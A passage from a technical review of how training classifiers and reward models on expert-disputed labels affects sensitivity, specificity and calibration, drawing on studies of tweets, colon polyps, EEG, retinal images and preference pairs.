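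Two of the combinations should be equal in size, so comparing them is a fairer test. Llama reached 82.5% accuracy when trained on four-to-one and three-to-two tweets, and 80.3% when unanimous tweets replaced the three-to-two ones. Qwen reached 81.9% and 82.3%, respectively. Neither combination was consistently better, whereas BERT clearly did worse when trained on disputed tweets.

One plausible reason for the contrast is that a large language model's pretraining included many plainly offensive and plainly harmless sentences, which largely make up for the consensus cases missing from the tweets it is later trained on. If so, training only on disputed cases should do the most harm to a classifier trained from scratch.

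An experiment without retraining fits this explanation. Lu and colleagues put one offensive and one harmless example into a model's instructions and varied how far annotators had agreed on them. For Qwen2.5-72B, which is larger than the other Qwen model, two unanimous examples raised accuracy from 72.1% with no examples to 77.9%. Two examples on which annotators had split three to two raised it to 82.6%. The differences were small for GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, which scored 80.1% with no examples, 80.9% with the unanimous pair and 81.2% with the three-to-two pair. A disputed example may be more useful to a model that already handles clear cases, because it shows where annotators draw the line between offensive and harmless.

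But accuracy has the same weakness as F1. A third of the test tweets are offensive, so an accuracy of 74% could mean 90% sensitivity with 66% specificity, or 50% sensitivity with 86% specificity. The training sets also differed in more than agreement. The training data contained only 475 tweets that all five workers had called offensive, so at most 26% of the unanimous set was offensive. The share in the three-to-two set was at least 43%. A model trained on a larger share of positives tends to flag more cases, whether or not annotators disputed them. Even if Lu and colleagues had reported a rise in false alarms, they could not have attributed it to disagreement without balancing the classes, as Leonardelli and colleagues did.

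Lu and colleagues do report a relevant bias in twelve models that they had not trained on the tweets. On average, these models correctly classified only 46% of the tweets that three of the five workers had called harmless, and raised false alarms on the rest. As with the chest X-rays, false alarms on disputed cases do not by themselves show that the training data caused them.

The strongest apparent benefit of training on disputed tweets was that Llama's confidence matched the workers' votes more closely. To measure confidence, Lu and colleagues ran the model five times on each tweet and took the share of runs that called the tweet offensive. They compared this with the share of workers who called it offensive, using mean squared error. Llama's error was 0.167 after training on unanimous tweets and 0.135 after training on three-to-two tweets, while Qwen's hardly changed. But a program that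 gave every tweet a confidence of 0.5 would also have an error of 0.135, because 0.5 is close to the workers' share on every disputed tweet. Llama's lower error may therefore mean only that it had become less decisive.

### Colon polyps and newborn seizures

*A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues, 2021) reports the best experiment with experts. Seven pathologists independently classified 3,152 images of colon polyps as showing either a hyperplastic polyp, which is usually harmless, or a sessile serrated adenoma, which can become cancer. On average, any two pathologists agreed on 72.9% of the images. The researchers labelled each image by majority vote, trained a standard image network on different parts of the data, and measured its AUC on 977 images not used for training.

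| Training images | AUC |
|---|---|
| 7–0 only | 0.799 |
| 6–1 only | 0.831 |
| 7–0 and 6–1 | 0.846 |
| All except 4–3 | 0.851 |
| All | 0.845 |

Dropping the images with four-to-three label splits raised the AUC by 0.006, less than the variation between repeated training runs. Wei and colleagues call this a slight improvement, but it also means that including the hardest cases did little harm here. By comparison, starting with a network already trained on ordinary photographs raised the AUC by 0.082.

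Their second row describes a classifier trained only on images on which at least one expert dissented, though they did not train one on the four-to-three images alone. This classifier ranked the test images better than the one trained on unanimous images, and nearly as well as the one trained on everything. Its AUC is evidence that training on disputed cases does not inevitably damage the ranking.

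This is only weak evidence against the claim, because a six-to-one vote is a very mild dispute. Suppose that seven experts vote independently on an image with vote share *q*, and that they split *a* to *b*. The odds that the majority is positive are then

[*q* / (1 − *q*)]^(*a* − *b*)

When raters split four to three on an image with *q* = 0.7, the majority label is positive 70% of the time. When they split six to one, it is positive 98.6% of the time. Six-to-one images therefore have nearly clean labels, and they probably include more varied and borderline examples than unanimous images do. They may combine the advantages of high-agreement and low-agreement data, and the same could be true of the four-to-one tweets that worked so well for Llama and Qwen.

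The training sets also differed in size. In the same study, doubling the training data from 200 to 400 images per class raised the AUC by 0.057, more than the difference between the six-to-one and unanimous rows. Wei and colleagues reported the average of each network's five best scores on the test images during training, so all the results are somewhat better than they would be in use. The AUC alone also cannot show whether sensitivity or specificity would fall.

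*Influence of human-expert labels on a neonatal seizure detector* compared a detector trained on one expert's labels with one trained on the consensus of several experts. It found differences between the two even when the experts disagreed only slightly, and concluded that excluding ambiguously labelled data is important. This may well be good advice for developers of seizure detectors. But even if excluding ambiguous samples improves a detector, one trained only on those samples might do badly in several ways, including by missing seizures.

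Excluding ambiguous samples can also change the class balance. In the Helsinki recordings, it would remove a much larger share of the seizure samples than of the non-seizure samples. A detector trained on the remaining data would see proportionally fewer seizures and might flag them less often. Its specificity could then improve because of the changed class balance, even if the cleaner labels had no effect.

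### Counting disputed cases as positive

The EEG pilot by Svantesson and colleagues is one of the few studies with confusion matrices, although it tests the effect of the labeling rule, not of case selection. Two specialists marked 1,709 and 1,430 discharges, with 886 in common. The researchers trained one classifier on the union of these marks, where a window is positive if either specialist marked it, and another on the intersection, where both must have marked it. Both classifiers used the same recording, and their training labels differed only for the 1,367 windows that just one specialist marked.

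Svantesson and colleagues scored each classifier against the kind of label on which they had trained it. The published counts give these rates:

| Trained and scored on | True positives | False positives | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 1,682 | 542 | 75% | 97% |
| Intersection | 475 | 387 | 54% | 98% |

The rows are not comparable because a disputed window counts as positive in the top row and negative in the bottom one. Flagging such a window is therefore scored as correct for the union classifier but as a false alarm for the intersection classifier.

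A fair comparison needs the same reference for both classifiers. The first specialist's marks can serve as that reference, because the paper reports how closely each classifier agreed with them. Working backwards from Cohen's kappa and the number of windows each classifier flagged gives the upper end of the sensitivity range for the union classifier and the lower end for the intersection classifier. The published values of Gwet's AC1 imply slightly different counts, so the ranges below allow for both coefficients.

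| Trained on | Sensitivity to specialist 1's marks | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 72–79% | 95–96% |
| Intersection | 43–46% | 98–99% |

Using the second specialist's marks gives much the same result. Counting every disputed window as positive therefore made the classifier far more sensitive and somewhat less specific. Both changes are in the direction expected from the any-positive rule, but the rise in sensitivity does not match the claim that sensitivity stays about the same.

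The researchers' choice of thresholds also produced part of this difference. They adjusted each classifier's threshold until it flagged about as many windows as its training labels marked. The union classifier flagged 2,228 windows at a threshold of 0.35, and the intersection classifier flagged 862 at 0.55. The lower threshold could account for some or all of the extra false alarms. The published AUCs don't resolve this, because the researchers calculated each one against a different set of labels.

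The location of the false alarms is more informative. The recording contained 8,107 periodic discharges, which are repeated waves that resemble the abnormal ones. All but 3 of the union classifier's 2,228 flags fell on these discharges, so its false alarms were almost all on lookalikes, as one would expect from a lenient label rule. A lack of training examples from the quieter parts of the recording is an unlikely problem here, because the researchers drew 15% of the examples from those parts, and the classifier learned not to flag them.

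The pilot is a 2024 study of a single patient, with training and test data from different parts of the same recording. It is more useful as a demonstration of the calculation than as an estimate of how other detectors would perform.

Changing the labels of disputed cases can have effects out of proportion to the change in the data. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, trained classifiers on posts that five annotators had each judged sexist or not. They used either the majority label or a "minority" label, the one that the fewest annotators chose. The two labels are opposite on the disputed posts, about a third of the total, and the same on the unanimous posts.

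The reversals nearly cancelled out, so that the share of sexist labels in the test data rose only from 31.5% to 34.3%. The classifiers' answers changed much more:

| | Labelled sexist in test data | Flagged by BERT | Flagged by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 31.5% | 31.5% | 28.3% |
| Minority label | 34.3% | 43.4% | 48.6% |

After training on minority labels, RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, flagged 48.6% of the posts, although the majority of annotators had called only 31.5% sexist. Even if it caught all of those, its other flags would be false alarms by the majority's standard, so its false alarm rate was at least 25%. BERT's was at least 17%. After training on majority labels, neither classifier flagged more posts than the majority had, so those figures don't set a minimum false alarm rate.

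Pandya and colleagues interpret this as a model amplifying a bias in its labels, and they suggest that developers choose a label rule to fit the task. A live-streaming channel that tolerates no sexism might accept the extra flags, while a large social network might not. The result is a reason to be careful with the label rule, because a developer who saw only the small rise in positive labels would not expect so many more flags. But reversing every disputed label is an extreme treatment, and the classifiers also learned from all the unanimous posts, so the experiment does not show how a classifier would behave if it were trained only on disputed posts with their majority labels. The experiment also predates 2025 and used small models.

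### Keeping the split in the label

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes the most recent experiment and gives figures for both kinds of error. An enthymeme is an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion unstated. For example, a tweet that condemns an official for imposing a vaccine mandate may leave out the premise that such mandates are wrong. At least three annotators looked for enthymemes in each of 1,482 tweets about Covid-19 and immigration, and two validators then reviewed their work.

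Pastor and Oostdijk trained one version of the language model DeBERTa on majority labels and another on soft labels that accounted for each annotator's apparent reliability. Their paper reports recall for tweets with enthymemes (sensitivity) and for tweets without them (specificity).

| Labels | Cross-validation: sensitivity | Cross-validation: specificity | Final test: sensitivity | Final test: specificity |
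|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 67.1% | 70.6% | 60.8% | 70.1% |
| Soft | 64.8% | 75.4% | 70.6% | 68.0% |

Pastor and Oostdijk emphasise the rise in sensitivity on the final test, from 60.8% to 70.6%. They argue that majority voting puts borderline enthymemes in the negative class, while soft labels let the model learn from them. Specificity fell by two points, so this part of the table loosely fits the claim, with more enthymemes caught but a few more false alarms.

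The pattern reversed in cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly trained on four fifths of 1,333 tweets and tested on the rest. Soft labels lowered sensitivity by two percentage points and raised specificity by nearly five. The final test contained only 149 tweets, and the rates imply that the whole gain in sensitivity came from detecting five more enthymemes. Cross-validation used about nine times as many tweets, but the researchers had also used them to choose the model's settings. It is safest to conclude that soft labels had no reliable effect on the balance between misses and false alarms.

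The two versions also differed in their loss function, the formula that determines how heavily training penalises each error. The majority version gave extra weight to errors on the rarer class, which by itself can make a classifier flag more cases. Pastor and Oostdijk acknowledge that their experiment does not isolate the effect of disagreement. It also does not test the effect of selecting which tweets to train on, because both versions trained on all of them.

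The study gives another example of how accuracy can mislead. A baseline that counted words reached 66.7% accuracy in cross-validation, close to the 69.4% of DeBERTa with majority labels, but it found only 2.9% of the enthymemes.

### The direct evidence

Nobody has yet shown or ruled out that training only on expert-disputed cases preserves sensitivity and lowers specificity. The tweet experiments suggest that such training can make a small model worse overall, with less or no harm to larger models, but they don't show which errors would increase. The polyp experiment suggests that mild disputes among experts do not worsen the ranking. In the EEG pilot, false alarms increased only alongside much higher sensitivity.

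The missing experiment would be easy to run. Wei and colleagues have released their polyp images with the level of agreement for each, and their basic network trains in six minutes on one graphics card. A researcher could train it on the images that split the seven pathologists four to three, on all the disputed images, and on random samples of the same size and class balance from the full set. The test set contains 360 precancerous and 617 harmless polyps, enough to estimate a sensitivity or specificity near 80% to within about four percentage points. If the claim is right, the networks trained on disputed images should flag more harmless polyps than the networks trained on random samples at the same sensitivity, including among those that all seven pathologists called harmless.

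In the table, "history" marks results from before 2025.

| Study | Annotators | Training data | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (history) | Two annotators | 453 agreed concepts, with 65 disputed ones as the test | Misses it, because the design is the reverse |
| Leonardelli and colleagues (history) | Five crowd workers | 900 three-to-two tweets, compared with 900 unanimous ones | Misses it: performance fell, but F1 does not show which errors increased |
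| Wei and colleagues (history) | Seven pathologists | Six-to-one images only, compared with other levels; never four-to-three alone | Weakly contradicts it: the ranking was better than with unanimous images, but set sizes differed |
| *Influence of human-expert labels on a neonatal seizure detector* (history) | Several experts | One expert's labels, compared with consensus labels | Misses it: no training on ambiguous data alone |
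| Svantesson and colleagues (history) | Two specialists | All windows, with disputed ones counted as positive or as negative | Supports only the rise in false alarms: sensitivity rose too, and the thresholds differed |
| Pandya and colleagues (history) | Five annotators | All posts, with disputed labels set to the majority or reversed | Misses it: many more flags, but from reversed labels |
| Lu and colleagues | Five crowd workers | 1,800 three-to-two tweets, compared with 1,800 from each other level | Misses it: accuracy does not separate the errors, and class balance differed |
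| Pastor and Oostdijk | At least three annotators and two validators | All tweets, with majority or soft labels | Misses it: no selection, and the direction of the effect reversed between tests |

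## Ways to train on disagreement

Most developers have both consensus and disputed cases, and have to decide what to do with the disputed ones. Every method for using them depends on an assumption about why the experts disagreed.

### Filtering

The simplest method is to drop every disputed case and train on the rest. It treats disagreement as error, or at least as something a classifier cannot learn from. If three experts vote independently on a case with vote share *q* and all agree, the odds that they agreed on a positive label are

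*q*³ / (1 − *q*)³ = [*q* / (1 − *q*)]³

Filtering therefore cubes the odds. The boundary stays at *q* = 0.5, so an ideal classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would keep its sensitivity and specificity. But its scores would become more extreme. A case that 30% of experts would call positive would score only 0.07.

Filtering leaves real classifiers with less information near the boundary. In the made-up collection of 1,000 scans, it keeps 94% of the clear scans but only 25% of the 100 borderline ones. A classifier trained on what remains should do well on clear cases but might misplace the boundary in either direction, which would raise one error rate and lower the other.

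Filtering can also shift the class balance. Suppose again that each expert recognises 80% of positives and clears 95% of negatives, and that the features do not show which cases are hard. Three experts will agree on 52% of the positives and 86% of the negatives. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier trained on the agreed labels will flag only cases with at least a 63% chance of being positive, so sensitivity falls and specificity rises. Lowering the threshold to 0.37 would correct this. Under the same conditions, training only on disputed cases raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

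When the errors are random, filtering may be unnecessary. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trained a network on 50,000 images of handwritten digits after changing some labels at random. With half the labels wrong, its error rate rose only from 1.0% to 2.3%, and with 80% wrong it was 8.2%. The correct label was still the most common one for each digit, so the mistakes averaged out. But training on 60,000 labels that were 80% wrong worked only about as well as training on 1,000 correct ones. Experts' errors also tend to cluster in particular kinds of cases, where they would not average out.

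Many organisations cannot filter in this way because only one expert judges each case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studies one example, a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Its workers decide which calls to investigate. Existing models help them by predicting whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home, but some children at risk need a different kind of help. The agency also learns the outcome only for the calls it investigates.

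De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and estimated how much each worker's past decisions had influenced each prediction. If a prediction was confident and rested on the decisions of many workers, they inferred that workers would agree about the case. They trained their final model on the workers' decisions for these cases and on the later outcomes for all the others, so cases near the boundary stayed in the training data. The method significantly improved precision for high-risk cases that the outcome alone had missed.

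This approach assumes that consistent experts are correct. If they are, the model should become more sensitive to risks that the recorded outcome misses. If they share a prejudice against some families, the model will raise more false alarms about those families. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone cannot show which is happening. They suggest comparing results across demographic groups, which may reveal a problem but cannot rule one out.

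### Annotator error models

Another approach keeps the disputed cases and gives more weight to the better experts. Raykar and colleagues assume that every case has one true label and that each expert has a fixed sensitivity and specificity, so a dispute means that somebody made a mistake. The developer knows neither the true labels nor the experts' error rates, but can estimate each from the other:

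1. Give each case a starting probability of being positive, equal to its share of positive votes.
2. Estimate each expert's sensitivity by adding up the probabilities of the cases that the expert called positive and dividing by the total for all cases. Estimate specificity in the same way, from the negative votes and the probabilities of being negative.
3. Train a classifier on these probabilities, so that it gives each case a score *p* based on its features.
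4. Combine *p* with the votes to get a new probability for each case, then repeat from step 2 until the estimates settle.

The formula for step 4 is

new probability = *ap* / [*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)]

where *a* is the chance of getting exactly these votes if the case is positive, and *b* is the chance if it is negative.

Suppose experts B and C call a scan positive and expert A calls it negative. By the current estimates, A is right about 90% of positives and 90% of negatives, and B and C are right about 70% of each. The classifier's score is 0.5. Then

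*a* = 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049

*b* = 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081

new probability = 0.0245 / (0.0245 + 0.0405) = 0.38

The scan's probability started at 0.67, so the update reversed the majority's label. The scan's features can restore that label. If the classifier had used them to score the scan at 0.8, the new probability would be 0.71.

On the log-odds scale, the weight of an expert's vote is the log-odds of their sensitivity plus the log-odds of their specificity. This gives A a weight of 4.4 and B and C 1.7 each, so B and C together cannot outweigh A. An annotator who answers at random gets a weight of zero, even if most of their answers are positive. If the assumptions hold, the procedure should therefore improve both sensitivity and specificity and correct for experts who lean towards one label.

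The procedure's weakness is that it rewards agreement. Suppose three experts agree on 80 of 100 scans, calling 30 positive and 50 negative, and B and C outvote A on the other 20, of which A calls 10 positive and 10 negative. After one round, A's estimated sensitivity is 83% and specificity 89%, compared with 92% and 94% for B and C. If the classifier gives a scan the average score of 0.4 and only A called it negative, the estimated probability that it is positive rises from 0.67, the share of positive votes, to 0.97. That increase is appropriate if A is careless, but if B and C learned the same bad habit from the same teacher, the procedure gives their mistaken label a probability of 0.97.

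Raykar and colleagues' method lets a developer who has reason to trust A build that trust into the estimates, which works like adding imaginary cases. Adding 100 positives of which A caught 90 would raise A's estimated sensitivity from 83% to 88%. But the developer needs outside evidence about A, and the method still treats a considered minority view as a mistake.

### Soft labels

With soft labels, the developer does not decide who was right. The training target is *v*, the share of the panel that voted positive, and the usual loss function is the cross-entropy

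loss = −[*v* log *p* + (1 − *v*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the classifier's score. The loss is smallest when *p* equals *v*. For a case with two positive votes out of three, a score of 0.67 has a loss of 0.64 and a score of 0.95 has a loss of 1.03. A majority label would set *v* to 1, and the losses would be 0.41 and 0.05, which pushes the classifier towards certainty. If a training program accepts only yes-or-no labels, Raykar and colleagues suggest copying the case. Eight positive copies and two negative ones have the same effect as a soft label of 0.8.

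This method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of expert opinion, so a careless vote counts as much as a considered one. The method's effect on the error rates depends on the threshold. For panels of three, the table gives the vote share *q* above which an ideal classifier would flag a case.

| Training labels | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus cases only | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
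| Majority labels, all cases | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Soft labels, all cases | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.5, all three classifiers have the same false positive and false negative rates. At 0.1, all three catch every positive, but the one trained on soft labels raises the most false alarms. At 0.9, none raises false alarms, and the one trained on soft labels misses the most positives. The three classifiers rank the cases identically, so a developer who switches to soft labels should choose the threshold again before judging whether the classifier is better or worse.

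In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026), soft labels improved calibration (how closely scores match the observed shares) but not the yes-or-no decisions. Three annotators marked eight emotions in 1,677 sentences of Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The researchers trained BERT on hard labels, on soft labels, and on soft labels weighted by how intense the annotators judged each emotion to be.

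| Labels | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.681 | 0.616 |
| Soft | 0.577 | 0.589 |
| Soft, weighted by intensity | 0.548 | 0.607 |

Part of the gain in calibration probably comes from the label rule. The hard labels counted an emotion as present if any annotator had marked it, so a model trained on them was bound to overestimate the vote share. A model trained on majority labels might have come closer. The F1 scores may also slightly understate how well the soft models can do, because both did best at a threshold of 0.10, the lowest the researchers tried. Each result comes from a single training run. Still, the results fit the expectation that soft labels mainly change the model's output scores. Pastor and Oostdijk's results fit it too, since they found no consistent effect on misses and false alarms.

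One of the three annotators chose an emotion for only 184 sentences and left most of the others blank. Ohman and Koufakou treated the blanks as missing, since annotators could choose "no emotion". Counting the blanks as negative votes would have turned one annotator's lack of effort into judgments that the novel's sentences expressed no emotion, and those judgments would have gone into the soft labels.

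### Separate outputs for each annotator

A soft label does not record who cast each vote. Guan and colleagues kept that information when they trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy on 126,522 retinal images. The network had one output for each of the 30 ophthalmologists who had graded at least 1,000 images, and one shared output for the remaining doctors. All 31 outputs used the same image-processing layers. For each training image, the researchers adjusted only the outputs of the doctors who had graded it. To grade a new image, they averaged all 31 predictions.

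They also trained a version that gave the doctors different weights. For each image, they combined the predicted grades of the doctors who had *not* graded it and adjusted the weights so that the result matched the grades of those who had. The method assumes that doctors have stable habits and that some habits are more useful than others.

Three retina specialists settled disputed test labels by discussion. Guan and colleagues report specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 97%, so moving the threshold to trade sensitivity for specificity cannot explain the differences.

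| Training method | Error over five grades | AUC | Specificity at 97% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the doctors' grades | 23.8% | 0.9711 | 79.6% |
| Labels from an annotator error model | 23.7% | 0.9700 | 80.0% |
| Separate outputs, equal weights | 21.9% | 0.9728 | 81.8% |
| Separate outputs, learned weights | 20.6% | 0.9745 | 82.7% |

Using separate outputs with learned weights lowered the false alarm rate from 20.4% to 17.3% without missing more disease. The annotator error model, which is similar to Raykar and colleagues' procedure, made almost no difference.

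The gain depends on the reference labels. On a second set of images, which ordinary ophthalmologists graded without discussion, the weighted network's specificity was 93.5%, below the 94.6% of the network trained on average grades. A network trained on the average may reproduce grading habits that the ophthalmologists share, which would help it when their grades are the reference. The two sets of images also came from partly different sources, so this explanation is uncertain.

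The network could also learn only so much about individual doctors. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade 55.4% of the time, and one doctor who graded an image twice repeated the grade 70.7% of the time. If those figures are comparable, lasting differences between doctors account for only about a third of their disagreement. Training on all five severity grades mattered far more than modeling each doctor separately. When Guan and colleagues trained on a yes-or-no label instead, specificity at 97% sensitivity was only 63.1%.

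Separate outputs also seem useful for detecting seizures in newborns. In *Modelling Individual Experts in Neonatal Seizure Detection Algorithm Development*, Galvez, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) compared three ways for a neural network to handle disagreement among experts, and concluded that modelling the experts separately improves results.

This approach requires many labels from each expert, so researchers have to decide whether several experts should label the same cases. *Labeler-hot Detection of EEG Epileptic Transients* (Czekaj, Ziembla and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of labelling work among three technicians. In one design, all three labelled the same events in infants' EEG recordings, and the researchers trained the classifier on the consensus. In others, each technician labelled different events or different recordings, and the classifier could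 receive the technician's identity as an extra feature.

Having the technicians label different events, rather than the same ones, raised average precision (a summary of precision across all levels of sensitivity) by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points. Giving the classifier the identity of each labeller helped further. But when the technicians labelled the same events and the researchers trained on all the conflicting labels, the classifier did worse than with consensus labels. The benefit therefore seems to come from training on more varied events. Czekaj and colleagues show only the best settings for each design, which makes such small differences less certain. When only one person labels each event, as in the more efficient designs, nobody can tell which events are disputed.

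### Group-aware aggregation

Modelling every annotator separately preserves careless votes along with considered ones. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a statistical model designed to remove the careless votes and keep lasting differences between groups. In the model, each item has one true label per group, such as one for men and one for women. Annotators give their group's label when they are paying attention, and otherwise answer from personal habit, regardless of the item. The model jointly estimates the groups' labels and each annotator's rate of careless answers.

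For example, suppose only one member of a group has labelled a comment, and called it offensive. If that annotator is attentive 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, they had a 90% chance of voting this way if the group's label is "offensive" and a 10% chance if it isn't. With no other information, the probability that the group's label is "offensive" is then 90%. For an annotator who is attentive only 30% of the time, it is 65%.

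Ivey and colleagues tested the model on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five votes on each of 500 items. As the groups' views diverged, older methods recovered fewer and fewer of the minority's labels, while the new model recovered most of them. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumes a single truth. But it overestimated disagreement between the groups when they rarely differed, so some of its estimated differences will be spurious.

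The main practical limit is the number of votes from each group. If 20% of annotators belong to the minority and five are chosen at random for each item, about a third of items get no minority vote and another 41% get only one. In the simulations, five votes per item were enough for 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of annotators, but 15 were not enough when it made up 10%.

The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers with a separate output for each demographic group and compared their predictions with the votes of new annotators from each group. For politeness, classifiers trained on labels cleaned with NUTMEG predicted these votes better than those trained on majority votes or raw votes. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. People within each group apparently disagreed about vulgar or sarcastic comments, and NUTMEG can only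 model such disagreement as carelessness.

Sensitivity and specificity have to be calculated separately for each group, because the same comment can be a true positive for one group and a true negative for another. If the method works, it should raise sensitivity to content that only a minority finds offensive. Flags on that content are false positives by the majority's standard, and the platform has to choose which standard to apply, whichever training method it uses.

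### How well models predict disagreement

A developer could try asking a large language model to predict how people would disagree instead of collecting several people's labels for each item. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. It compared models trained on human feedback with reasoning models trained to work through problems with checkable answers. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

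The reasoning models predicted the split better in only 18% of matched comparisons on cases where at least a third of annotators had dissented from the majority. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. Step-by-step reasoning helped the models trained on human feedback, however, which suggests that the reasoning models did worse because of how they were trained. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that the reasoning models usually answered as if everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the comparison may not hold for current ones.

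None of the language models did well on these strongly disputed cases. The average error in the predicted share of positive votes was at least 0.19 for every type of model and prompt. Always guessing 50% would have given an error of at most 0.17, although that guess has an unfair advantage on cases selected for being nearly evenly split. Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human votes often did better than the language models. On a random sample of hate speech, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.55 for the best fine-tuned model and 0.46 for the best language model. For chatbot preferences, both correlations were low, and the fine-tuned model did worse (0.02, compared with 0.23 for the language model).

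Asking a model directly what share of people would say yes predicted disagreement better than running it ten times and counting its answers, but the repeated runs were better at predicting the majority label. A model can therefore predict the majority label well and still misjudge how many people disagree with it.

Models that predict individual annotators' ratings do worst on the annotators who disagree most with others. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 such algorithms on 46 datasets. The squared prediction error rose by 0.025 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033) for each standard deviation increase in how often an annotator differed from others who had rated the same text. On this scale, an error of 1 means the prediction was off by the full rating range. The number of texts an annotator had rated made no significant difference.

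This result is discouraging for methods that keep individual votes to represent minority views, unless most of the dissenters were careless. Careless annotators also disagree with others more often, and no model can predict random answers. The study can't distinguish them from people with unusual but stable opinions, because it is correlational and doesn't measure how consistently annotators repeat their own ratings.

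### Referral to human reviewers

A developer can also leave some decisions to people, and the usual proposal is to refer cases for human review when predicted disagreement is high. De-Arteaga and colleagues, for instance, suggest using their estimate of expert consistency to decide which cases a model should defer.

Whether a review is worthwhile depends on the effort it takes and the harm done by the errors it prevents. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a miss as a loss of 9, and a review as a loss of 0.3, and that review always gives the right answer. If a case has probability *s* of being positive, flagging it without review has an expected loss of 1 − *s*, and leaving it unflagged without review has an expected loss of 9*s*. Review has a lower expected loss than either option when *s* is between about 0.03 and 0.70. It reduces expected loss the most at *s* = 0.1, where flagging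 and not flagging have the same expected loss.

However, disagreement is highest at a probability of 0.5, so it is not quite the right criterion for referring cases. If the probability also equals the vote share, two experts would disagree 38% of the time about a case at 0.75 and 10% of the time about a case at 0.05. A rule based on disagreement would refer the case at 0.75 first, although only the case at 0.05 is worth reviewing at these costs.

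Reviewers also make mistakes. When the pool of experts is evenly divided, one more expert does no better than a coin toss, so the reviewer needs more information or colleagues to consult. The sleep technologists settled all 30 of their disputed stretches through discussion, but this took three experts' time. Reviewers may also defer to the classifier. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on algorithms for cases unlike those in the training data.

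The number of reviews needed to catch most disputes depends on how predictable the disputes are. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 retinal images are disputed and a model predicts which ones with an AUC of 0.78, as Raghu and colleagues' model did for high versus low disagreement. If the scores for disputed and undisputed images follow bell curves of equal width, a clinic would have to review about 480 images to catch 80% of the disputes. With 22.5% of cases disputed and an AUC of 0.58, the best that Borgohain and Mariathas achieved on HealthBench, the number rises to about 730 per 1,000. Choosing cases at random would take 800.

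Referring cases with high predicted disagreement should reduce false alarms on those that experts find doubtful. It would do little about false alarms caused by gaps in the training data, such as those on scans with a surgical scar beside a harmless spot. Experts agree about those scans, so an accurate model of disagreement would not refer them.

Reviewing every flag would catch these false alarms, but review time rises quickly as specificity falls. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, a fall in specificity from 95% to 70% raises the number of flags from 5,850 to 30,600. At two minutes per flag, review time rises from 195 hours to 1,020.

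Developers who refer cases to reviewers should score the classifier and the reviewers together. Referring the 338 disputed cardiomegaly X-rays and scoring Gemini 3 only on the rest would inflate its specificity, just as dropping them did. The accuracy of the decisions patients receive would also depend on how the reviewers decided those 338 cases.

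## Reward models: what false alarms mean when the data are comparisons

A developer who accepts every response above some reward score is using the reward model as a classifier. But most reward models learn from preference pairs, and annotators who compare two responses don't have to label either one good or bad. The term "false alarm" therefore needs a new definition, and training on disputed pairs has different effects from training on disputed scans.

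### The Bradley–Terry model

Most developers link scores to comparisons with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and *z* is the gap *r*(A) − *r*(B), then

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The gap, A's score minus B's, is the log-odds that annotators prefer response A. At a gap of 0, they are equally likely to prefer either response. The chance that they prefer A is 73% at a gap of 1 and 90% at a gap of 2.20. Adding 10 points to both scores leaves the gap unchanged, so a score by itself does not show whether a response is good.

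*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula assumes an annotator perceives each response's quality as its score plus random noise, and picks whichever response seems better. The formula also assumes that the noise is equally large for every response.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce the cross-entropy loss, as with soft labels for classifiers. For a pair that A won, the loss is

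log(1 + e^(−*z*))

which is 0.11 if the model gave A a 90% chance. If B had won that pair, the loss would be 2.30. When several annotators judge a pair, developers can train on the majority's choice or on the share who preferred A.

### No rare class and no lenient label rule

A preference pair can list its responses in either order. "A beat B" and "B lost to A" are the same record and give the same loss. A developer could make 10% or 90% of the labels positive by reordering the pairs, so the share of positive labels has no meaning.

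Two of the ways disputed data can lower a classifier's specificity don't apply to comparisons. Selection can't make the rare class look more common, because neither class is rare. A developer also can't sensibly count any positive vote as a positive label. If annotators split three to two between responses A and B, and a single vote for the first response made it the winner, whichever response was listed first would win.

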